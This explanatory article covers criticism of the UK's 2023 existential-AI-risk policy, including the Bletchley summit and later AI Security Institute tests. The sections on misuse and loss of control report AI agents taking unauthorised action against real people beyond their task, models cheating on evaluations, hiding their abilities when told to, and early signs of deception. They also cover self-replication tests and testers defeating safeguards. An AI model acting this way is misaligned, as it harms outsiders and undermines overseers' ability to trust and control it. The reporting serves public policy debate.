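# Criticism of the UK government's 2023 focus on existential AI risk

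## The UK's 2023 turn to extinction risk and the people who objected

In 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government in Britain put the extreme risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) at the centre of its AI policy. It funded a team of researchers to test the most powerful models, hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park, and founded a permanent institute for AI safety. Trade unions, rights groups, academics, some technologists and members of both Houses of Parliament objected. Most argued that ministers had focused on the wrong dangers or listened to the wrong people, though few thought AI harmless.

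### The terms of the dispute

Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The standard example is a system that pursues its own aims and that nobody can stop. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) says that to pose an existential risk, a system would have to outpace the safeguards against it, gain control over critical systems and prevent people from switching it off.

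Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass harm short of extinction. For example, a terrorist group could use an AI model to help make a pathogen that kills many thousands of people. This could happen even if the AI never escaped human control.

Present harms come from AI systems already in use. For example, a recruitment company's shortlisting software might mark down applicants from groups that employers have long passed over. Ministers used a fictional company of this sort as an illustration in their own policy paper of March 2023.

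The UK government used "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. In late 2023 these were mostly large language models, which learn to produce text by predicting the next word across vast numbers of documents. *Frontier AI*, the government's discussion paper for the summit, gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples. It left out AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because AlphaFold cannot do as wide a range of tasks.

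When ministers chose frontier AI as their subject, they excluded many of the systems that worried their critics most. A simple shortlisting program, for example, falls outside the definition however many applicants it rejects unfairly. Some present harms remained in scope, because frontier models can already do harm, for instance by producing convincing false news.

### From the white paper to the safety institute

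The UK government began 2023 with a different emphasis. Its white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), published on 29 March, asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own sectors: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions and seek redress. The principles had no legal force at first. Ministers expected to require regulators to take account of them later, but only if experience showed the need, and they proposed no new regulator or AI law. They warned that bias and discrimination would undermine public trust. They mentioned existential risk in a box about a planned central team to monitor AI risks, and classed it, along with AI-related biosecurity risks, as "high impact but low probability".

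Two events in late May 2023 moved extinction risk up the agenda. On 24 May Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, then the three leading developers of frontier models. According to the joint statement in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed dangers ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". Six days later, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), from the San Francisco non-profit the Center for AI Safety, announced a single-sentence, 22-word statement. Its signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) reported more than 350 signatories. They included the three chief executives Sunak had just met, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and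 Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

Sunak shared the statement on Twitter and told broadcasters that he wanted people to feel reassured because the government was "looking very carefully at this" (STV News, *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*). The white paper, then two months old, avoided new legal duties. Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, contrasted this policy with the warning of extinction and reported a concern that existing regulators would lack the power to curb the dangers.

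Prime Minister Sunak responded in *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), announcing on 12 June that the same three companies would give the government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. He also promised a global summit on AI safety and pointed to £100 million for an expert taskforce. Ministers had committed that money in April, before the extinction statement, to a Foundation Model Taskforce meant partly to help Britain adopt the new models and partly to make them safe. On 18 June the government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce.

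By September the taskforce was publicly presenting itself as a safety body. In its first progress report, on 7 September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced its new name and gave "potentially significant frontier risks" as the reason. Hogarth described catastrophic risks in the report: a model that is good at writing software could strengthen cyber attacks, and one that is good at biology could make biological threats worse. He also argued that the state needed its own experts because, without a neutral tester, the companies would be evaluating their own models. When he arrived in June, he wrote, the responsible department employed roughly 1,500 civil servants but only one frontier AI researcher.

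The older policy continued alongside the new one. On 19 September, ministers told the UK Parliament in *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) that the central risk team promised in the white paper now existed and would track existing as well as emerging risks.

The government set out its position most fully a week before the summit, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). Sunak said at the Royal Society on 26 October that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and could help terrorists and criminals. He then turned to the possibility that humanity might lose control of AI completely, which he placed among "the most unlikely but extreme cases", and quoted the extinction statement in full. He also said that some experts thought this would never happen, that nobody should lose sleep over it, and that Britain would not "rush to regulate" a technology it did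 not yet understand. Instead, he announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models for everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks.

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged both short-term and longer-term risks from AI. Companies agreed to let governments test their next models. Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, noted that Sunak did not explain how this went beyond the access that three of them had promised in June. Bengio agreed to lead an international report on the science. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which a later government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

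The law changed much less than the institutions did. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI, records that Sunak's government held back from regulating the development of frontier models. Labour promised to fill the gap when it won power in 2024 but had not done so when the paper appeared. Because there was no frontier AI law to dispute, much of the argument over 2023 is about attention, expertise and access to ministers.

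### What the summit was meant to cover

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants and the public, set out two categories of risk for the Bletchley summit. Misuse covered cases where a model helps somebody carry out a biological or cyber attack, develop dangerous technologies or interfere with critical systems. Loss of control covered advanced systems that might not act in line with human values and intentions. This scope did not match extinction risk exactly, though the summit is easily remembered as a conference about human extinction.

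Extinction is the extreme case of the second category, loss of control. A system could escape its operators' control and do serious but limited damage, and officials described loss of control in a single line that did not use the word extinction. When the UK government published the summit's five objectives on 4 September, its example of a danger was the spread of information that could undermine biosecurity. Critics who described the whole programme as a response to science fiction therefore left out half of it. But the prime minister had made the link with extinction himself, in May and again in a speech at the Royal Society.

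In the same introduction, officials acknowledged that the summit would leave aside misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation. They called these real concerns, but wrote that the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G7's Hiroshima process and the white paper's UK regulators were already working on them, and that the summit would complement those efforts. Officials also limited attendance to around 100 people to keep the discussion small and focused.

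The agenda turned out to be somewhat wider. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries, 1 November* (2023), one session on the first day dealt with the effects of frontier AI on society, including crime, elections and global inequality. Ministers later told the UK Parliament, in *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), that participants had disagreed about which risks should come first but had noted that work on frontier risks did not exclude work on existing harms. Whether the government could do both in practice, with limited staff and ministerial time, became one of the main points of dispute.

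### The critics and the people who answered them

Complaints about the Bletchley summit were familiar before it began. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank, Gill (2023) recorded criticism of the summit's "narrow cast list" and its "doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks". Gill credited Sunak with trying to lead, and thought Covid had shown that governments were right to attend to improbable disasters.

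The Trades Union Congress, the federation of most British unions, was concerned about software used to hire, monitor and dismiss people. It organised an open letter to Sunak on 30 October with the digital-rights organisations Open Rights Group and Connected by Data. Rights campaigners had more grievances, including police surveillance and automated decisions about welfare.

Academic critics had objected months earlier, within hours or days of the extinction statement. The Science Media Centre collected several of their comments for journalists in *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield, denied that AI posed an existential threat and pointed to inaccurate and prejudiced systems in policing, job interviews and airport surveillance. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, the national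 institute for AI and data science, believed that technology companies were using talk of superintelligence to divert attention from their own decisions. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, worried more about democracy than about human extinction.

British academics were divided, however. In the same collection, Maria Liakata, of Queen Mary University of London, agreed that people should discuss and reduce the risk of extinction, but she ranked fake content, job losses and the concentration of power above it. Tony Cohn, of Leeds, thought human-level AI was not imminent but wanted planning for much more powerful systems to start immediately.

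The best-known dissenter in the industry was Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. Neither he nor Meta's leaders signed the extinction statement. Some startup founders worried that safety rules written with the largest laboratories in mind would burden everyone else. Perrigo reported that some delegates and observers at the summit also objected, including Vidushi Marda, of the non-profit REAL ML in Bangalore, and Amba Kak, who ran the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry. Kak nonetheless welcomed what she saw as a late move towards nearer-term risks.

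The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee pressed ministers for AI legislation in August 2023. In February 2024, the Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded that the government had taken too narrow a view of AI safety.

A small group from Pause AI protested outside the gates of Bletchley Park. Pause AI campaigned for a temporary halt to the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Unlike most of the summit's other critics, the protesters thought the government had recognised the right danger but done too little about it.

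Five people answered most of the criticism. Sunak made the case for focusing on extinction risk in public, and Michelle Donelan, who led the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), made it to Parliament and the industry. But on the eve of the summit, Donelan told guests at Google DeepMind's headquarters that the biggest risk was "missing out" on what AI could do, and that too much fear would keep it out of hospitals and transport.

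Hogarth spoke for the taskforce. He had founded the concert service Songkick and the venture fund Plural, and had co-written an annual survey of AI since 2018. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he agreed on his appointment to sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models. Matt Clifford, co-founder of the startup investor Entrepreneur First, and Jonathan Black prepared the summit as the prime minister's two representatives. Clifford was also vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board. Emran Mian, a director general at DSIT, answered as a senior civil servant.

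The objections that they faced come down to four charges:

- Speculation: ministers built policy on a danger for which there was little or no evidence.
- Displacement: attention to existential risk reduced attention to present harms, or action on them.
- Exclusion: the government gave too small a part to workers, to civil society (organisations outside government and business, such as charities and unions) and to people whom AI already affected.
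- Outside influence: the agenda came from AI companies with something to gain, or from effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the ways of doing most good and part of which gives priority to existential risk.

A person can accept some of these objections and reject others. A union official might believe that AI could one day kill everyone and still resent having no say in the summit's agenda. A computer scientist might think extinction by AI is a fantasy but see no harm in a government team that studies it.

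## Was the risk speculative?

Critics who called the government's case speculative meant different things. Some meant that no existing AI model could do what ministers feared, and others that nobody could forecast whether a future model would. Another complaint was that "frontier AI" was too vague a category for rules. Critics often treated these objections as one, but they need separate answers and are in some tension. If AI's future abilities can't be forecast, nobody can be confident that it will stay harmless.

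### Models that did not yet exist

Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, objected before the extinction statement appeared. On 15 May 2023, after Hinton had begun to warn about large language models, they urged people to recognise when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to focus on current problems.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after the statement, argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. It said the industry leaders who signed should shut down their data centres at once if they believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If they did not believe this, it was hard to see why extinction by AI belonged beside a pandemic that had not ended and a nuclear threat that the war in Ukraine had made imminent.

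In the headline of a June 2023 editorial, the science journal *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The editors called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive, in a passage that Price and Connelly (2023) quote in *Nature and the Machines*.

The government's side largely agreed with these critics about the models of 2023. According to the chairs' summaries that the UK government published during the Bletchley summit, current models posed no existential risk. They were fairly easy to control because they needed human prompting, usually failed at planning over time, and could do little in the physical or online world by themselves. GPT-4 and its equivalents made attacks only "slightly easier" for unskilled people. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running the startup Inflection AI, told reporters at the summit that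 he knew of no evidence that models of GPT-4's size presented significant catastrophic harms, "let alone any existential harms". But he thought the question would be sensible for models 10, 100 or 1,000 times larger, which Perrigo reported he expected within three or four years.

The main disagreement was over what a government should do about a danger that has not yet arrived. Huw Price, a philosopher, and Matthew Connelly, a historian who ran Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, answered *Nature* with the safety engineering rule that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Their main example was the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers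 put the risk at about one in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price and Connelly proposed that figure as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might threaten the whole species. They thought it absurd to suggest that anyone had yet shown AI to be that safe.

This is a good reply to *Nature*'s dismissal, but it leaves the size of the risk unknown. Analysts can estimate the danger of flying from millions of past flights, but they have no comparable record for extinction. The rule also covers any catastrophe that nobody can rule out, so a government needs a further reason to spend money on this one. Price and Connelly's reason was that some of the field's leading scientists were worried, though others, such as LeCun, were not.

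### Clifford's argument from investment

Sceptics also doubted that anyone could predict AI's development far enough ahead to make policy. In an article for The Conversation in June 2023, AI researchers called superhuman AI even more speculative than AI with general human abilities, and said people could no more understand it than an ant can understand people. After Sunak's Royal Society speech, Matthias Holweg, a professor of operations management, said in Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* that AI was several key stages of development away from becoming so powerful or going out of control. He also saw no credible path to sentience, although the government's account of existential risk did not require AI to be sentient.

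Michael Frank, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, wrote in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that technical experts also disagreed. Some thought superintelligence could arrive in the 2020s, while others thought language models were too flawed ever to surpass human intelligence.

Matt Clifford used this uncertainty as part of his case for acting. On 8 November 2023, a week after the summit, the chair of the Commons committee on science and technology asked him what the government had meant by safety. His answer, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), went roughly as follows:

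1. OpenAI finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of about $60 million.
2. In 2024, OpenAI and others would release models with 10 to 100 times that investment, or about $600 million to $6 billion.
3. Models tend to become more capable as developers invest more in them.
4. Neither the government nor the developers could say before building a model what it would be able to do, particularly in specific fields.
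5. By default, a very wide range of people would be able to use the new models, and some of them might wish others harm.

Clifford concluded that the state had to find out what powerful models could do and who should have access to them. He did not think companies could manage this alone, because they lacked the secret knowledge needed to test for the worst cyber and biological threats. OpenAI had also spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious rival, and he expected competition to make such a delay much harder next time. He also told MPs that the risk from current models was "relatively low", but he rejected the contrast between short-term and long-term risks because the models that concerned him were only months away.

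This is a persuasive case for testing. It requires only that a dangerous skill might appear and that looking for it is cheap compared with the harm. Emran Mian told the committee that the AI Safety Institute had £100 million for that financial year and the next. But the argument does not establish that the new models would be dangerous. Greater investment makes a model more capable in general, but helping somebody plan a biological attack takes particular skills, and Clifford himself said that nobody could predict those. The five steps also don't mention extinction, so a critic could accept all five and still think that Sunak should not have quoted the extinction statement.

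On 30 October, Michelle Donelan told technology companies and researchers at London's Guildhall that the summit would move the discussion from the "speculative and philosophical" to the "scientific and empirical" (*Science and Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan's speech at Guildhall*). This was a fair answer to the critics, but she weakened it in the same speech by declaring that science fiction was "now science reality", before the new institute had published any results. Mian was more careful, telling MPs that much of the taskforce's early work, which officials had presented at the summit, had not been peer reviewed.

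### "Frontier" as a moving target

Andrew Strait, an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies data and AI, objected to the word "frontier". In July 2023 he called it an "undefinable moving-target term" that kept existing models out of regulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. The magazine traced the term to a paper that OpenAI had published earlier that month. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI then adopted it for a joint industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

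Strait was writing before the government published its own definition of frontier models. The companies defined them as models that *exceed* the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Taken literally, this excludes every model already on sale. The government's definition covered models that *match or exceed* the most advanced ones, so it included GPT-4 in 2023. Strait's complaint about existing models therefore applies much more to the industry's definition than to the government's.

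His complaint about movement applies to both. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 and is not one now, though it can still do everything it could do then. This is not a big problem for a team choosing which models to test, because the newest models are the most likely to have unexpected abilities. Clifford hoped that any company working so close to the frontier that its systems' abilities were unknown during training would eventually join the testing agreement. A law would need a firmer boundary, because a company has to know before it trains a model whether a duty applies, and a dangerous model does not become safe when a better one appears.

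Later evidence has strengthened this part of Strait's case. In 2026, the government's testers found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, according to a summary in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Users can cheaply strip an open-weight model of its trained refusals, and its developer cannot recall it. A rule that covered only frontier models would therefore stop applying to a dangerous skill at about the time open-weight models acquired it, when it would be hardest to contain.

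### What later tests found about misuse

By late 2025 the AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 advanced systems. That December it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first overall account of the results, and the biology findings bear directly on the question Clifford had left open. In 2022, models did worse than people with relevant doctorates on open-ended biology questions. Models overtook these experts in 2024 and then pulled well ahead.

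The institute also asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for a difficult virology procedure. The odds of producing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The size of the benefit is uncertain, but there is little doubt that the models helped. Building a weapon would take much more than a feasible plan, however, and the models of 2025 also struggled to complete a multi-stage DNA design task.

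Companies had meanwhile added safeguards to stop their models from answering dangerous requests. The institute's testers got past the safeguards on every system they tried, but doing so became harder. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to defeat those of a model released six months later.

Models improved even faster at hacking. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 9% of the institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks, which are designed for someone with less than a year's experience. By late 2025 they completed about half, and one model had completed some tasks that normally require more than ten years' experience.

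The testers also measured how long a task a model could reliably complete on its own, based on the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 they estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 they had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that newer models had surpassed that projection too. The sceptics were right that nobody could forecast these abilities precisely, but the specialists had underestimated how fast they would improve.

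In the most demanding tests, a model must break into a simulated company network through a long series of steps without human help. At the end of 2025, models still rarely got far. In the spring of 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a 32-step simulation, succeeding in three of its ten attempts.

The institute then spent five months building a much harder network, called Zero Energy. Unlike its earlier simulations, this one had no deliberately planted way in, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. On 1 December 2026 the institute announced that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into it in all 12 attempts. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest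 cyber test in five hours* that the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to hold for "a lot longer".

The test conditions favoured the attacker. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results do not reflect what members of the public can do with the models. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category.

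Clifford's forecast has therefore held up well in its general direction, but less well in its timing. He expected the change with the models of 2024. That year's biology results support him, but the most striking hacking results came in 2025 and 2026. Investment was also only part of the cause. The institute credits better algorithms and data as well as more computing power, and later the use of models as agents that carry out many steps in a row. All this evidence comes from tests of what models can do, so it shows that the means of catastrophic misuse are becoming easier to obtain, but not how likely anyone is to use them.

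### Loss of control and extinction

The evidence on loss of control is weaker, though there is much more of it than in 2023. The AI Security Institute tests for abilities that a system would need to escape human control, such as self-replication, which includes acquiring computing power and copying itself onto new machines. On simplified tasks of this kind, the success rate rose from under 5% for the best model of early 2023 to over 60% for two models by summer 2025. The testers thought those models unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Some models could also hide their abilities during a test when told to, but as of December 2025 the institute had seen no model spontaneously try to replicate itself or hide its abilities.

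The second *International AI Safety Report*, part of the series that governments commissioned at Bletchley, appeared in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to it (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The report found that AI systems had become better at working autonomously and that the risk of losing control remained, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Bengio, who chaired the work, pointed to early signs of deception, cheating and awareness of being tested. He told Transformer, in the interview *Yoshua Bengio*, that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

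Later in 2026 the government's own AI Security Institute reported a more serious case. While comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models, it discovered that AI agents had gone beyond their task and taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In September the institute added that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

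Agents that attack outsiders without permission are a small example of what officials in 2023 called loss of control. They are not an example of existential risk as the government defined it, because no system has gained lasting control of critical infrastructure or prevented people from switching it off. However, the chairs' reassurances at Bletchley that models needed human prompting and generally failed at long plans are no longer true. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful attack on Zero Energy lasted about 15 hours, with no human help. A model that can work towards a goal for that long will not necessarily resist its operators, but nobody can now dismiss the possibility by saying that AI cannot plan.

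Experts still disagree about how to estimate the danger from this evidence. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback and advised the taskforce in 2023, has long warned that AI systems could take control from people. One argument for this worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, so models learn to game the grading. There is some evidence of such gaming. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. But the argument that such cheating leads to seizing power still rests mostly on reasoning about future systems.

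On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil argued against a sudden explosion in AI's abilities in the near term. Erdil expects full automation to take decades, and so disagrees with the most urgent forecasts about pace. Even if AI outperformed every expert, that would not by itself mean that people had lost control of it.

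## Did talk of extinction push present harms aside?

The displacement claim is that attention to existential risk took up time needed to address present harms, which could happen even if the risk is real. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two American critics of the AI industry, made this claim in Scientific American in 2023, accusing AI companies of producing research that misdirected regulators towards "imaginary scenarios".

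*Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (Grunewald, 2023) collected similar statements from that summer and autumn. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, warned that lawmakers' attention and resources would shift away from existing harms. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then a senior executive at Meta, feared that speculative predictions would crowd out more immediate challenges. Grunewald, who worked in AI governance, complained that people on both sides rarely offered evidence.

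The argument has three premises:

1. Attention, money and legislative time are limited.
2. In 2023, talk of extinction took a large share of them.
3. That share would otherwise have gone to present harms.

If all three are true, present harms received less attention than they otherwise would have. Few people would dispute the first. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, Blake Richards and three fellow researchers added that people take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a whole society can focus on one subject.

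The third premise is the hardest to test because it concerns something that did not happen. Suppose a minister spends ten hours a month on AI, eight of them on present harms. Fear of extinction then raises the total to thirty hours, with the extra twenty taken from subjects other than AI. Present harms still get eight hours, even though their share has fallen from 80% to 27%. Grunewald pointed out that interest in one danger of a technology might even increase interest in its other dangers.

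*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, also questions the causal reasoning in one version of the displacement claim, which holds that talk of extinction does damage by increasing hype and investment. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development that followed made people worry about extinction. It accepts, however, that technology executives who resist regulation and recommend self-regulation could distract from present harms.

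Talk of extinction might have drawn public concern, time at the Bletchley summit, or government lawmaking and spending away from present harms. Each possibility needs its own evidence, because a survey can measure what people worry about and a timetable can show what delegates discussed, but neither can show what a government did at home.

### "Existential for him"

Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, gave the best-known speech against a narrow view of AI safety. She spoke at the American embassy in London on 1 November 2023, the first day of the summit. The White House published the full text as *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Harris accepted that AI-enabled cyber attacks and AI-formulated bioweapons were profound threats that needed global action, but she said other threats were already causing harm and that, to many people, these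 "also feel existential".

She gave the example of an elderly man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked whether that was not existential for him. She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and about the family of a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She also suggested that a flood of AI-enabled falsehoods was existential for democracy. She concluded that AI safety should cover the "full spectrum" of risk, from threats to humanity to threats to individuals and communities.

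Harris was right that a harm can be grave without threatening the species. A man who dies because he can't get treatment loses his life just as he would in a global disaster. If extinction is terrible partly because of what it does to each person who dies, his death matters for the same reason.

But Harris used "existential" both for threats to humanity's survival, such as cyber attacks and bioweapons, and for a threat to one person's life or livelihood, as in her example of the elderly man. Her comparison does not show how a government should divide its effort between his case and a small chance of a disaster that kills millions. Ministers would need to know how many people each danger affects, how likely it is, and how much they can do about it, and Harris did not compare the dangers in this way. Nor did she claim that talk of extinction had taken anything from the people in her examples.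 She asked for a wider definition of safety, which a government could adopt while continuing its work on threats such as bioweapons.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI's current social and political effects could make other existential risks worse. If so, even a government that cared only about human survival would have a reason to tackle some present harms. Harris's democracy example fits this argument, since a country that cannot agree on basic facts might handle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis badly. The elderly man's loss, another of her examples, matters whether or not it endangers anybody else. The paper proposes ways in which present harms could add to existential risk but leaves estimates of their likelihood to later research.

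### What delegates discussed at Bletchley

The government's introduction to the summit named misuse and loss of control as the main subjects and left bias and misinformation largely to other bodies. On 16 October, the government published a longer list of subjects in its programme for the first day. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit’s day one agenda revealed* (2023) reported that the topics would include election disruption, the erosion of social trust and the worsening of global inequalities.

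Amba Kak, of the AI Now Institute, told Perrigo that early signals had suggested a summit almost entirely about harms on the horizon, and that nearer-term risks seemed to have been added late. The dates are consistent with her account, since the programme came out about two weeks before the summit. It also came out before Harris's speech and the unions' open letter of 30 October, so neither can explain the change. Earlier criticism might explain it, but the timing alone does not prove that it did.

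On the first day, delegates held eight roundtables. Four were about what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do. The other four were about risks, and the UK government published summaries that list their subjects and chairs:

- Misuse of frontier AI, including biological and cyber attacks, chaired by the Canadian minister François-Philippe Champagne.
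- Unpredictable advances in AI's abilities, chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
- Loss of control, chaired by the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo.
- The integration of frontier AI into society, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford's Cyber Policy Institute.

Social harms had one of the four risk sessions. Of the other three, only the session on loss of control had a summary that dealt with existential risk in the government's sense. That summary raised the possibility of tighter restrictions on some frontier development, or even a pause. The programme favoured dangerous abilities and catastrophic risk over social harms, but human extinction did not dominate the summit.

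According to the summary of the session on society, governments should make better use of their existing tools and clarify how current rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property applied to AI. Testers should measure social effects where people use the models, and keep measuring them. Governments should also involve a wide range of citizens, including young people, for instance on advisory boards. In language close to Harris's, the summary called the social risks "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

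Present harms came up in other sessions too. Participants in the roundtable on national policy thought it important to address existing as well as emerging risks. Those in the session for scientists, chaired by the government's chief scientific adviser, wanted to understand the risks of current models and warned against a concentration of power like that seen with the internet.

The official conclusions still gave some subjects priority over others. In the chair's statement on 2 November, the UK government said participants had recognised misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability as "particularly pressing". It also recorded "substantive discussion" of wider social issues and noted suggestions that these might also be urgent threats. Ministers gave the UK Parliament much the same account.

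Officials also secured a firmer commitment on extreme risks than on social ones. Matt Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that nine companies had agreed to let governments test new models for the most extreme risks. The agreement was voluntary, and Clifford acknowledged that the companies could withdraw, but he described no comparable agreement to test for discrimination.

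Grunewald doubted the displacement claim overall but conceded that the roundtables were some evidence for it. He thought the evidence was weak because an international summit has good reason to concentrate on inherently global dangers. A summit on the environment might likewise discuss climate change rather than litter, even if its hosts cared more about litter. The comparison works well for a small company's shortlisting program, which a national regulator can deal with, but less well for bias in a frontier model, which people in many countries use.

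### The model that gave working-class users less ambitious advice

Clifford rejected reports that the organisers had left bias out. He told MPs that government testers had opened each roundtable by presenting their early work, and that one presentation was about bias and social harms. The testers had varied the cues a model received about a user's social class, and the model gave less ambitious advice when the cues suggested that the user was working class.

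The taskforce found this present harm by testing a frontier model, which shows that a team set up to look for dangerous abilities could also look for discrimination. If a school used such a model for careers advice, the model might steer a poorer pupil towards a less demanding course without anybody noticing.

Clifford did not tell the committee how large the difference was or how often it appeared. Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, asked whether the committee could see the presentations, and Emran Mian promised a response. The experiment also provides no evidence about the simpler programs that employers and public bodies were already using, which fell outside the definition of frontier AI.

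Clifford called unacceptable bias "a safety risk", but he told the committee that one of the big unanswered questions after the summit was whether to count bias and unequal economic effects as safety issues. He accepted that the summit had focused in particular on catastrophic risk and said other work at DSIT covered the wider harms.

His main reply was that long-term and short-term risks were not really separate, because much more powerful models were only months away. That answers the charge that the government cared only about the distant future, but not the claim that talk of extinction pushed present harms aside, because two urgent problems can still compete for the same officials.

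Mian thought the press had "massively oversold" another division, between civil society groups worried about present risks and technical organisations or companies worried about existential ones. He said the civil society groups at the summit did not fall neatly into either camp, and that companies did a lot of work on bias and transparency. This is a fair point about people's interests, but it doesn't show how the government divided its time, because officials can care about both subjects and still spend most of their time on one.

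The Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the summit's narrow scope, but it also made a better case that work on present harms and work on existential risk could help each other. It wanted a definition of safety that covered the full range of harms from many types of AI. It said this "need not be a zero-sum game", because testing before release, clearer accountability and public involvement would help with many risks at once. An opinion article in TIME gave the example of independent audits, which had already exposed bias in facial recognition and might one day catch a system that was subverting human control.

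If this is right, the third premise of the displacement claim is partly wrong, because some spending on frontier safety also protects against present harms. The amount of protection depends on what the testers look for. For example, a laboratory that tests only whether a model can help make a pathogen will not discover that the model gives working-class users worse advice.

### The Lords committee asks for a rebalance

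The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* on 2 February 2024, three months after the summit. The report drew on 41 expert witnesses and more than 900 pages of written evidence. The committee supported the government's overall approach and called the summit a significant achievement, but concluded that ministers had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety".

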